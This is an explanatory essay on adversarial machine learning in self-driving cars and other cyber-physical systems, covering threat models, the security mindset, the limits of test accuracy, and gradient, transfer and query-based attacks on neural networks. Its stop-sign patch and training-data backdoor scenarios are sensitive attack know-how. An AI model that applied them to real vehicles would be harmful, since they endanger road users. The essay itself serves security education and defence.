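# Adversarial machine learning in cars, aircraft and other cyber-physical systems, and the case for a security mindset

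## Where do neural networks sit in cars, aircraft and industrial plants, and who might attack them?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how designers can prevent it. Much of the early work dealt with spam filters and image classifiers, where a failure produces a wrong label. Failures have more serious consequences in cyber-physical systems such as cars, aircraft and water plants, where software reads sensors and moves physical things. In his talk abstract *Trustworthy Machine Learning (TML)*, Somesh Jha identifies self-driving cars and aviation as areas where an adversary can do serious damage. Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also works on computer security, adds that researchers need to study the full system and not only its learned parts.

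Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers train a network with an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. A network trained on labelled photographs of roads takes the pixel values of a new photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.97" or "stop sign, 0.92". Engineers can measure how often the labels are right on photographs they have collected, but they can't tell from the parameters what the network will return for every other possible photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone builds to make the model give a wrong output.

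*Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), produced by a working group that the US standards agency NIST convened, defines cyber-physical systems as those that combine computation, communication, sensing and actuation (the moving of brakes, motors and valves) with physical processes to do time-sensitive work. Such a system usually runs in a closed loop. It measures its surroundings, computes a response and acts, and the action changes what it measures next. A household thermostat does this without any machine learning. In a car, the loop has to close within a fraction of a second, and an error affects later measurements because a wrong steering command moves the car and the camera then films the road from the wrong place.

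### One second of driving

Take a car that approaches a junction with a stop sign at 50 km/h. In one second it covers about 14 metres, and in that second its software runs through the same chain of steps many times. Two surveys describe the chain in nearly the same terms: Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. (The letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey.)

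A car's cameras record images, while its lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves. A satellite receiver supplies the car's position, and an inertial measurement unit records its acceleration and rotation. Perception software then turns these measurements into a description of the road, such as a stop sign ahead on the right, a van in the next lane and a lane line on each side. Neural networks do most of the perception because nobody has managed to write rules by hand that describe how pedestrians look in all kinds of clothing and light.

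Localisation works out where the car is, and it must be precise enough to identify the lane. Zhang and colleagues explain that self-driving cars compare satellite fixes or camera images with a detailed map and rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Localisation often uses geometry and statistics more than learning, although some designs use neural networks for part of it.

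Tracking links the objects that perception detects in each frame to those it detected in earlier frames. If the van disappears from a single image, the tracker can briefly estimate its position from its earlier movement. Prediction uses these tracks to estimate where the van will be over the next few seconds, typically with a learned model. Zhang and colleagues point out that these steps can filter out errors or amplify them. A tracker may compensate for one missed detection, but a predictor may forecast a collision close by from a phantom vehicle at medium distance.

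Planning chooses what the car should do. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, divides it into mission planning, behaviour planning and motion planning. In the example, mission planning has set the route through the junction, behaviour planning selects "stop at the line", and motion planning computes a path and speed profile that avoid collisions, feel comfortable and stay within the car's physical limits. Planning uses hand-written rules, numerical optimisation and learned models, in proportions that vary by company. Control, the last step, converts the planned trajectory into steering angles and brake pressure, usually using conventional control theory and no neural network.

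Research on attacks has focused on the components that use machine learning. Shen and colleagues collected 53 papers published up to 2021 on attacks and defences for the AI parts of self-driving cars. More than 86% of the work targeted perception, mostly camera perception, and none studied prediction or planning.

A newer design, the end-to-end system, replaces this chain of separate modules with a single network, though engineers often keep control separate and use the network only for perception and planning. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that such designs were used only for demonstration, because separate modules are easier to debug and allow hard-coded safety rules. That is no longer true. Tesla has repeatedly argued that camera-based end-to-end networks are the core of the solution, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026), and it carries paying passengers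 with nobody at the wheel.

Drones and ground robots share the modular chain, but a drone depends more heavily on its inertial measurement unit, which it needs to stay level. According to Zhang and colleagues, the innermost control loops of PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, run at 400 cycles a second, and the loops that follow a path run at 100 to 250. In larger aircraft, conventional control software has long done the flying, and neural networks are mainly candidates for tasks such as recognising a runway in a camera image. In industrial plants, too, fixed logic usually opens the valves. Neural networks there more often monitor sensor readings for signs of a fault or an intrusion, so an attacker who fools one silences an alarm but does not directly move any equipment.

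### Who is driving

How much harm a fooled network can do depends partly on whether a person is supervising it. The car industry sorts driving features into the six levels defined by SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The examples below follow PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign.

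| Level | Official name | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human, with warnings or momentary help | Blind spot warning |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human, with help in steering or in speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, who must supervise constantly | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, until it asks the human to take over | Traffic jam chauffeur |
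| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, under limited conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, under all conditions | As Level 4, but everywhere |

The main divide is between Levels 2 and 3. Features up to Level 2 assist a driver, while from Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The level describes the feature in use, not the car, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street.

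The standard's levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, even if people behave differently in practice. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on, and who still has the role of driver. At Level 2, then, a person is supposed to notice when the network misses a stop sign, but may not. The standard also leaves out automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment. Emergency braking still acts on camera or radar data, so an attack on perception can affect a car whose owner thinks of it as entirely manual.

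Both kinds of operation are now common in the United States. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, and its rivals Motional and Zoox also carry passengers without a driver in Las Vegas. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to state tracker figures reported in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). These are Level 4 services, each confined to its own area. In October 2026, private Tesla owners could get only the supervised version of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which needs a human behind the wheel. Tesla aims to switch on unsupervised driving in some customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's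 *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026).

### Reliability, safety and security

NIST lists reliability, safety and security as separate parts of a system's trustworthiness, along with privacy and resilience. The first three concern different causes of failure, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech.

Reliability concerns random faults, such as a loose cable, a fogged lens or a failed memory chip. Engineers estimate how often these faults occur and add backup parts. Suppose each of two cameras has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two chances gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail.

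Safety means the absence of unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, and a system can be unsafe even when every part works as built. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes three robotaxis entering one closure on US Route 101. Waymo said the latest encounters on that road caused no injuries or collisions. It had already recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The report mentions no attacker. The software handled construction zones badly, and the regulator judged the danger unacceptable.

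Security means that no such harm occurs even when someone tries to cause it. A misleading pattern placed on the road appears in front of both cameras at once, so their failures are no longer independent and the figure of 1 in 100 million does not measure the risk. An attacker can also create rare conditions deliberately. Anyone who learned which arrangement of cones and signs a robotaxi fails to recognise, and then set it out on the road, would turn a safety problem into a security problem without touching the car. A high score on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence about how a system will perform under attack.

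### The parts of a threat model

No system is secure against every attacker, so a claim that a system is secure should specify the attacker. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, two engineers can disagree about whether a car is secure while one is thinking of a teenager with a marker pen and the other of an intelligence service.

Shen and colleagues found three main aims in attacks on the outputs of a car's AI components. The first is to create a safety hazard, for instance by making the car fail to detect a van ahead. The second is to cause a traffic violation, which can get the owner fined and damage the company's reputation. The third is to strand the car and block the street behind it, for example by making its software register a traffic light as permanently red. Other goals include learning where a passenger has been.

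Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how each change to the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can still feed the model inputs and record its outputs. Others develop their attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Surveys also include grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows only some of the design.

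Almost anyone can tamper with the road surface or the objects beside it. People with the right equipment can feed sensors false physical signals, such as laser pulses or radio waves, which is known as sensor spoofing. Attackers can also work through the supply chain, by tampering with a component, a software update or a pre-trained network that the manufacturer obtains from outside. Some of the training data may also come from sources that strangers can edit.

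What an attacker can access depends on when they act. An attacker who acts during training changes the model itself, usually to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later activates. During operation, an attacker changes only the model's inputs.

Suppose a person wants a car to miss the stop sign at the junction described above. The target may be any passing car or one particular car, and the attack may need to work every time or only once. In each case it is a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected (an appearing attack makes the system detect a false one). If the car runs openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose code is public, the person can download the software and work white-box. If it is a robotaxi, the network is a trade secret, and the person must either try stickers on the sign and watch how passing cars respond or rely on a transfer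 attack.

The simplest attack is to stick a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on the stop sign. This takes a ladder and a few minutes, and the attack happens while the network is in use. An attacker who can add pictures to the training data could instead label stop signs that bear a small yellow square as something else, then put a yellow square on the real sign a year later. This requires far more access and patience, but one success would affect every car that uses the resulting network. Unscrewing the sign also works on human drivers, so it falls outside adversarial machine learning, which is concerned with signs that still look like stop signs to people.

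A useful threat model also states the conditions under which the attack has to work. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If its detector would normally recognise the sign from 80 metres away, the car has 48 metres, or about 3.5 seconds, in which a detection would still allow a gentle stop. At ten images a second, the patch has to defeat the detector in most of about 35 images, each taken from a different distance and a slightly different angle. After that, the car could still stop within about 12 metres by braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, so the patch has to keep working for roughly another 1.5 seconds.

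An attack that fooled the network in all those images would succeed at the model level, because the model's output would be wrong. It would succeed at the system level only if the car drove through the junction without stopping, and a car whose map records a stop sign there might stop anyway.

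## What is the security mindset, and why is test accuracy not enough?

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described a way of thinking that he believed didn't come naturally to most people, engineers included. Good engineers think about how to make a thing work, while people with a security mindset think about how someone could make it fail. His first example was a toy ant farm sold without ants. Buyers mailed the company a card with their address, and it sent them a tube of live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send them to any address that anyone wrote on the card.

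Schneier also liked an example from a student on a computer security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her surname. Most customers would be glad of the convenience, but she wondered who else could drive away in a car that way. Schneier argued that voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols had poor security because their designers lacked this habit and were too busy making the systems work to notice how people might exploit them.

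In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, Ed Felten of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that security people dislike even failures that seem harmless, because a clever adversary can combine several of them into something dangerous. He gave the example of companies that wanted no replies to their automated flight notices and bank messages, and often used a made-up sender address at donotreply.com. Somebody registered that domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained account statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The senders could have avoided this by working out what mail might end up at the address, or by deciding that sending mail to a domain they didn't control was a bad idea, whatever the mail contained. Felten preferred the second approach because it protects people who fail to think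 of the attack.

Suppose a car's detector registers a stop sign whenever the camera films a certain advertisement on a bus shelter, and the car drives on because its map shows no stop sign there. An engineer might log the error as harmless, but an attacker would realize that the picture can trigger false detections at will, and would look for a road where the car has no map to correct them.

Jha applied the idea to machine learning in a January 2024 lecture at the University of Notre Dame, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and the Security Mindset*. According to a report from the university's Mendoza College of Business, he told students that designers of machine learning systems need this mindset and that "it's not enough to just look at accuracy". He added that leading experts had missed security problems too. To show how much harm a system can do when it fails, by mistake or through an attack,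 he cited 17 deaths and 736 crashes "due to the Tesla Autopilot".

### What the Autopilot figures count

Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance package, a Level 2 system. Jha's numbers match a Washington Post analysis of data from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to InsideEVs' *Dark Side Of Tesla Autopilot*, the Post found 736 US crashes involving Autopilot since 2019, 17 of them fatal. CarAdvice's *Tesla’s semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US* couldn't match the Post's totals to NHTSA's files. The Post counted 807 crashes across all makes from 2019 to mid-April 2023, but CarAdvice found 916 in the NHTSA data for the shorter period from July 2021, 754 of them involving Teslas.

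Both totals count crashes in which a system was in use, whether or not it caused them. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer must report a serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. That includes serious crashes in which a lorry hits a Tesla from behind while Autopilot is on, or in which the driver switched Autopilot off 20 seconds earlier. Manufacturers must file reports even if they haven't verified the details, and one crash can appear more than once. NHTSA doesn't adjust the numbers for miles driven, and it warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it about them.

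NHTSA looked into causes in a separate investigation, which it closed three months after Jha's lecture. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators describe their review of 956 crashes. They set aside 489, because the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, the data were too thin or the crash had nothing to do with the problem under study. That left 467:

| Type of crash | Number |
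|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering assistance by accident | 111 |

The investigators identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. They concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it too much and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla had already recalled the cars, about two million of them, in December 2023.

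Jha's count is therefore reasonable as a count of serious crashes in which the system had recently been in use, but the evidence doesn't show that all of them were "due to" the system. NHTSA could connect only about half of the crashes it reviewed to the fault it was investigating, and it described none of them as an attack. The investigation does support his broader advice to study the full system, because the fault was in how the car supervised its driver, which a camera network's accuracy score doesn't measure.

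### Average loss and greatest loss

Test accuracy is an estimate of an average. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the network. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the output is; in the simplest version it equals 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. If *D* is the distribution that images come from (roughly, how often each kind of image turns up), a normal test estimates

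average loss = E [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

where E stands for the average over pairs of images and labels drawn from *D*. An attacker can change the image by some amount *δ*, as long as the change stays within a set *Δ* of changes that the attacker is able to make. The matching quantity is

loss under attack = E [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with the maximum over every *δ* in *Δ*

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, uses this pair of expressions in his lecture slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2019) to explain how engineers train networks with and without an attacker in mind. If a network gets 5 of 1,000 test photographs wrong, its average loss is 0.005 and its accuracy is 99.5%. If an attacker can make the same network fail on 600 of those photographs, using a permitted change to each, its loss under attack is 0.6. An attacker who can also choose the scene,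 and who needs to succeed only once, will pick one of those 600, and the loss is then 1.

The difference is small in code. Nicholas Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, shows the usual evaluation as a few lines that pass the test images to the model and compare its accuracy with a target. His adversarial version first runs the images through an attack procedure that takes the model as one of its inputs. A fixed set of test images can't replace this procedure, because the images that cause errors differ from one model to the next.

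Collecting more ordinary photographs doesn't close the gap either, and a short calculation shows how far it gets. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in all of *N* test photographs. If its true miss rate is *p* and the photographs are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in *N* tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*, because a higher rate would have produced a perfect result less than 5% of the time.

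After 10,000 photographs without a miss, the miss rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 4,000 robotaxis that each pass 100 stop signs a day could still miss up to 120 signs a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion photographs without a miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the chance that a million random trials expose a one-in-a-billion failure as just under 0.1%.

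The bound also holds only for *D*, the distribution the photographs came from. If the engineers took them on dry roads in Arizona, the figure of 3 in 10,000 doesn't cover snow in Michigan. It doesn't cover a sign that an attacker has altered either, because the attacker chose that image and *D* almost never produces it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives a more extreme case in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, so the program would get a perfect score on any feasible random test. Someone who understands the program might still be able to construct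 a bad input directly. In Yudkowsky's account, the important condition is that some process searches for the bad inputs, and an intelligent enemy is the usual example.

### Two sensors that fail together

Engineers who worry about one sensor usually add another of a different kind. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same object is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

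If the failures are independent, as in the earlier example of two cameras, the lidar still misses 1 in 1,000 of the objects that the camera misses, so both sensors miss one object in a million. In fog, the two sensors tend to struggle at the same moments. If the lidar misses 1 in 10 of the objects that the camera misses, both miss 1 object in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many, even though each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged.

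Researchers have built objects that defeat both sensors. For such an object, each sensor's miss rate is close to 1, so the two sensors miss it together almost every time. Even if only one object in 100,000 on the car's route is of this kind, the overall rate of joint misses rises to about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the attacker. A second sensor still helps because it makes the attacker's problem harder, but how much harder depends on physics and engineering and can't be calculated by multiplying the two miss rates.

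### Making fewer assumptions

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into an easier and a harder half. In the easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, a programmer imagines attacks, including strange ones, and blocks each of them. The harder half is to look for the assumptions that the system's safety depends on and redesign the system so that fewer of them need to be true.

His example is a computer that has to check passwords. A simple design keeps them all in a file. A paranoid programmer encrypts the file in case a thief reads it. But the computer must decrypt the file at each login, so it has to store the key somewhere, and the thief may find that too. The programmer could hide the key, encrypt it with a second key and continue until there are seven keys. A thief who has found a way to read the whole disk will probably get all seven because, as in the two-sensor problem, finding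 the last key isn't independent of finding the first.

The better design stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. Security no longer depends on keeping the file secret, although a thief can still guess common passwords. Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defence. He objects to piling up weak barriers in place of one strong one, and he concedes that relying on two true assumptions is better than relying on a single false one.

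*Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017) shows what can happen when designers block attacks one at a time. It describes a program that took 500 malicious PDF files and repeatedly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of them. The program ran each variant in an isolated computer to check that it was still malicious, and kept the ones that a machine learning classifier called Hidost scored as least malicious. After 614 rounds, it had an evasive version of every file. The researchers then added evasive files to the training data and retrained Hidost. After two such retrainings, Hidost flagged 85% of the harmless files in one collection and 53% in another, too many for a practical scanner. The original had flagged practically none. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) advises designers to start from a clear threat model rather than from particular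 attacks.

For the stop sign, ordinary paranoia would mean adding photographs of stickered signs to the training data, then a detector for known patches, then another for the next kind of patch. A designer who wanted fewer assumptions would ask whether the car has to read the sign. It could stop wherever its map records a stop sign, regardless of what the camera detects, and slow down where the map and the camera conflict. A patch alone would then have little effect. This design relies on a current map and an accurate estimate of the car's position, so it is an improvement only if those are harder to attack than the camera.

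Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue for this kind of solution in general in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They point out that current methods of hardening a model are expensive and reduce its accuracy, and that other design choices may deal with the risk instead.

### How much success an attacker may have

Evans has also compared how much attack success different branches of security tolerate. The table follows his 2019 slides, but the thresholds come from Carlini's version, which credits Evans and is easier to read.

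| Field | Attack success probability | Considered broken at | Proofs of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ (1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸) | 2⁻¹²⁷ | Required |
| System security | 2⁻³² (1 in 4.3 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) | Common |
| Adversarial machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (certain success) | "making progress!" |

By this account, a cryptographer considers a cipher broken when someone doubles an attack's already negligible chance of working, while a machine learning researcher could present a defence as a success if it stopped half of the attacks.

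The machine learning row is a rough illustration, and Evans changed it between talks. In 2017 he gave 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁶, or 1 in 2,048 and 1 in 64, under a heading about random guessing. The rows also measure different things. The cryptographic figure is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try, while someone attacking an image classifier may try thousands of variations of each image.

The same 2019 slides report a black-box attack that Evans and his colleagues ran on several image classifiers. Against an ordinary classifier of everyday photographs, it succeeded on 98% of images, with about 30,000 queries per success. Against networks trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 65% of small colour photographs and 7% of handwritten digits, or about 1 in 14. Given this range, "1 in 2" is a fair middle value for 2019. Even the 7% rate is hundreds of millions of times the figure for system security,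 and recognising handwritten digits is far easier than interpreting a street scene.

Part of the gap between machine learning and cryptography comes from how hard machine learning tasks are to define. Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking a cipher, then try to prove that nobody with limited computing power can do it. Nobody has a comparable definition of what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign. Evans observes in *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* that people who could specify precisely what a model should do would not need machine learning to do it.

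### Failures that nobody selects

Readers of both essays objected that good engineers already think this way. One told Schneier that engineers must consider every kind of failure, including intentional ones, and others cited Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, about the role of failure in design. A programmer commenting on Felten's post argued that in a system with billions of events, chance produces more devious failures than any human adversary would. He said he treated possible faults as deliberate attacks even when no attacker existed, because that was the best way to find the faults.

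Pat Cahalan, another of Schneier's readers, answered that engineers do study failure, but mostly "unintelligent" failure. They ask what happens if the sideways force on a building exceeds some limit, if a flood softens the ground or if lightning strikes a power line. A storm is no more likely to hit a building because one of its joints is weak, so engineers can use weather records to estimate the danger. But a saboteur who has seen the drawings will attack the weak joint, and engineers can't estimate that danger from weather records.

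A commenter on Felten's post gave an example from software. Some document formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a long random sequence of bytes. The chance that the same sequence turns up inside the attachment is around 1 in 2¹⁹², which a programmer may safely ignore. But if the program derives its "random" sequence from the machine's identity, the time of day and a counter, somebody who knows these can predict the sequence and put it in a file on purpose. The chance may then rise to 1 in 100 or more. The programmer did consider this failure, and the estimate was correct for files that nobody had designed to cause it.

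The objection describes good engineers fairly, and a programmer who treats every fault as an attack already has the security mindset, whatever he calls it. But the reply is right that failure rates from tests and field records, which are reliable when nobody is choosing the failures, can be wrong by any factor when an attacker chooses them.

Cahalan also conceded that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer than to the security specialist. The 467 Autopilot crashes are consistent with that, since NHTSA attributed them to inattentive drivers, accidental disengagement and slippery roads. Whether attackers would cause more crashes depends on their motives and on the effort and expense involved, which test sets don't measure.

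## How does an attacker build an input that a neural network misreads?

The program that evaded the PDF classifier Hidost made random edits and kept the ones that helped. An attacker who can see inside a model can work faster by calculating how to change the input, using the same calculus that engineers use to train the network.

Training uses the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that measure how quickly the loss would rise with a slight increase in each parameter. The algorithm moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry's *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from an MIT course, shows that an attacker can use almost the same procedure. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the image's pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

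### The first gradient attacks

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients in this way against detectors of malicious PDF files. (The paper first appeared in 2013; the online copy is dated 2017.) The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, so the researchers let the attacker only add keywords, up to a fixed limit. At each step, the attack computed the gradient of the detector's score and moved in a direction that lowered the score. If a step exceeded the limit, the attack moved back to the nearest point within it.

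The simplest detectors were linear, meaning they multiplied each keyword count by a weight and added the results. They missed almost every malicious file after the attack added only 5 to 10 keywords. The best strategy against a linear detector never changes, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword reached the maximum count, then moved to the one with the next most favourable weight.

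Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first. For most malicious files, the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. Adding a second term to the attack's objective, which rewarded resemblance to harmless files, moved the files out of the flat regions, and many more of them evaded the network. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust.

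Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found the effect in networks that classify images, and they coined the term "adversarial examples", according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey. They wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives their method as a search for an image *x*′ that minimises

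*c* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)² + loss of *x*′ for the chosen wrong label

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. The attacker tries different values of *c* to find the smallest change that still fools the network. The search was slow, but on some sets of photographs people couldn't see the difference between the original and the altered image. The altered image often also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on different photographs.

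### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 for each pixel. The number *ε* is the largest change the attacker allows. The attack brightens or darkens every pixel by exactly *ε*, whichever raises the loss.

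The method made one well-known image network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with *ε* = 0.007, which in that network's units matched the smallest brightness step of an ordinary image file. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors used a much larger *ε* of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of that size is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. A type of network that normally gets about 1% of digits wrong then misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so its confidence scores couldn't serve as a warning.

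The gradient describes the slope only at the starting image, and the slope changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[ *x*ₜ + *α* × sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)) ]

The step size is *α*, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the limit on its change is 8 and each step is 2.5. If the first four steps all brighten the pixel, it goes to 102.5, 105, 107.5 and 110, and the projection then returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can darken again. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising it for the correct one.

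Mądry and his colleagues introduced PGD in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it many times from random starting points near the same image and found that the runs ended at different images with similar losses. From this they argued that PGD is about the strongest attack that gradients alone can provide, as *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) explains. The experiments don't prove this, because an image with a much higher loss could lie somewhere that none of the runs reached. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, nevertheless call PGD the de facto gradient attack in practice.

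### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, which works like the simplest of the PDF detectors, shows why changes too small to see can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so the classifier has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

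An attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random instead, about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down, and most of the effect cancels out. The average shift is zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical result lies from the average, grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

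√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The first shift is 388 times the second, and 388 is the square root of 150,528. Many classifiers convert the score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With this formula, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "no stop sign here" from 5% to 95%, while a typical random shift changes it from 5% to about 5.07%, even though the two changes to the image look equally faint.

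This is also why testing with random noise reveals little about attacks. In a related experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one copy of the digit network on images with added random noise of the same size as the attack. It still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the copy trained without the noise.

### Attacks from outside the model

A black-box attacker can't compute these gradients directly, and needs either a substitute model or a way to learn from the real model's outputs.

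In their experiments with PDF files, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector had trained on. The attacker submitted these files to the detector, recorded how it classified them and trained a substitute detector to classify them the same way. Files that the attacker designed against the substitute evaded the real detector almost as often as files designed with full knowledge of the real detector.

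Transfer is less dependable for road signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks which adjust individual pixels tend to overfit to the substitute, exploiting quirks that other models don't share. The paper's attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator to produce whole pictures, resembling logos or graffiti, that a sign recogniser takes for a particular road sign. Across a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions, it succeeded 83.3% of the time, about 4.9 times as often as an older pixel-based attack. How well an attack transfers thus depends partly on how the attacker builds it, so poor results from one method don't show that a secret model is safe.

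The attacker can instead query the target. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by brightening one input slightly, noting how much the score changes, and repeating this for every other input. For the image in the linear example, a single gradient would take 150,529 queries, one for each input and one for the original image. Newer methods need far fewer because they measure the slope along selected directions and reuse information from earlier steps. Random search tries random changes without estimating the gradient and keeps any that lower the correct label's score.

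A decision-based attack works even when the system returns only a label. The attacker can start with an image that the model misclassifies, then gradually change it to resemble a correctly classified original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The result looks more and more like the original but is still misclassified.

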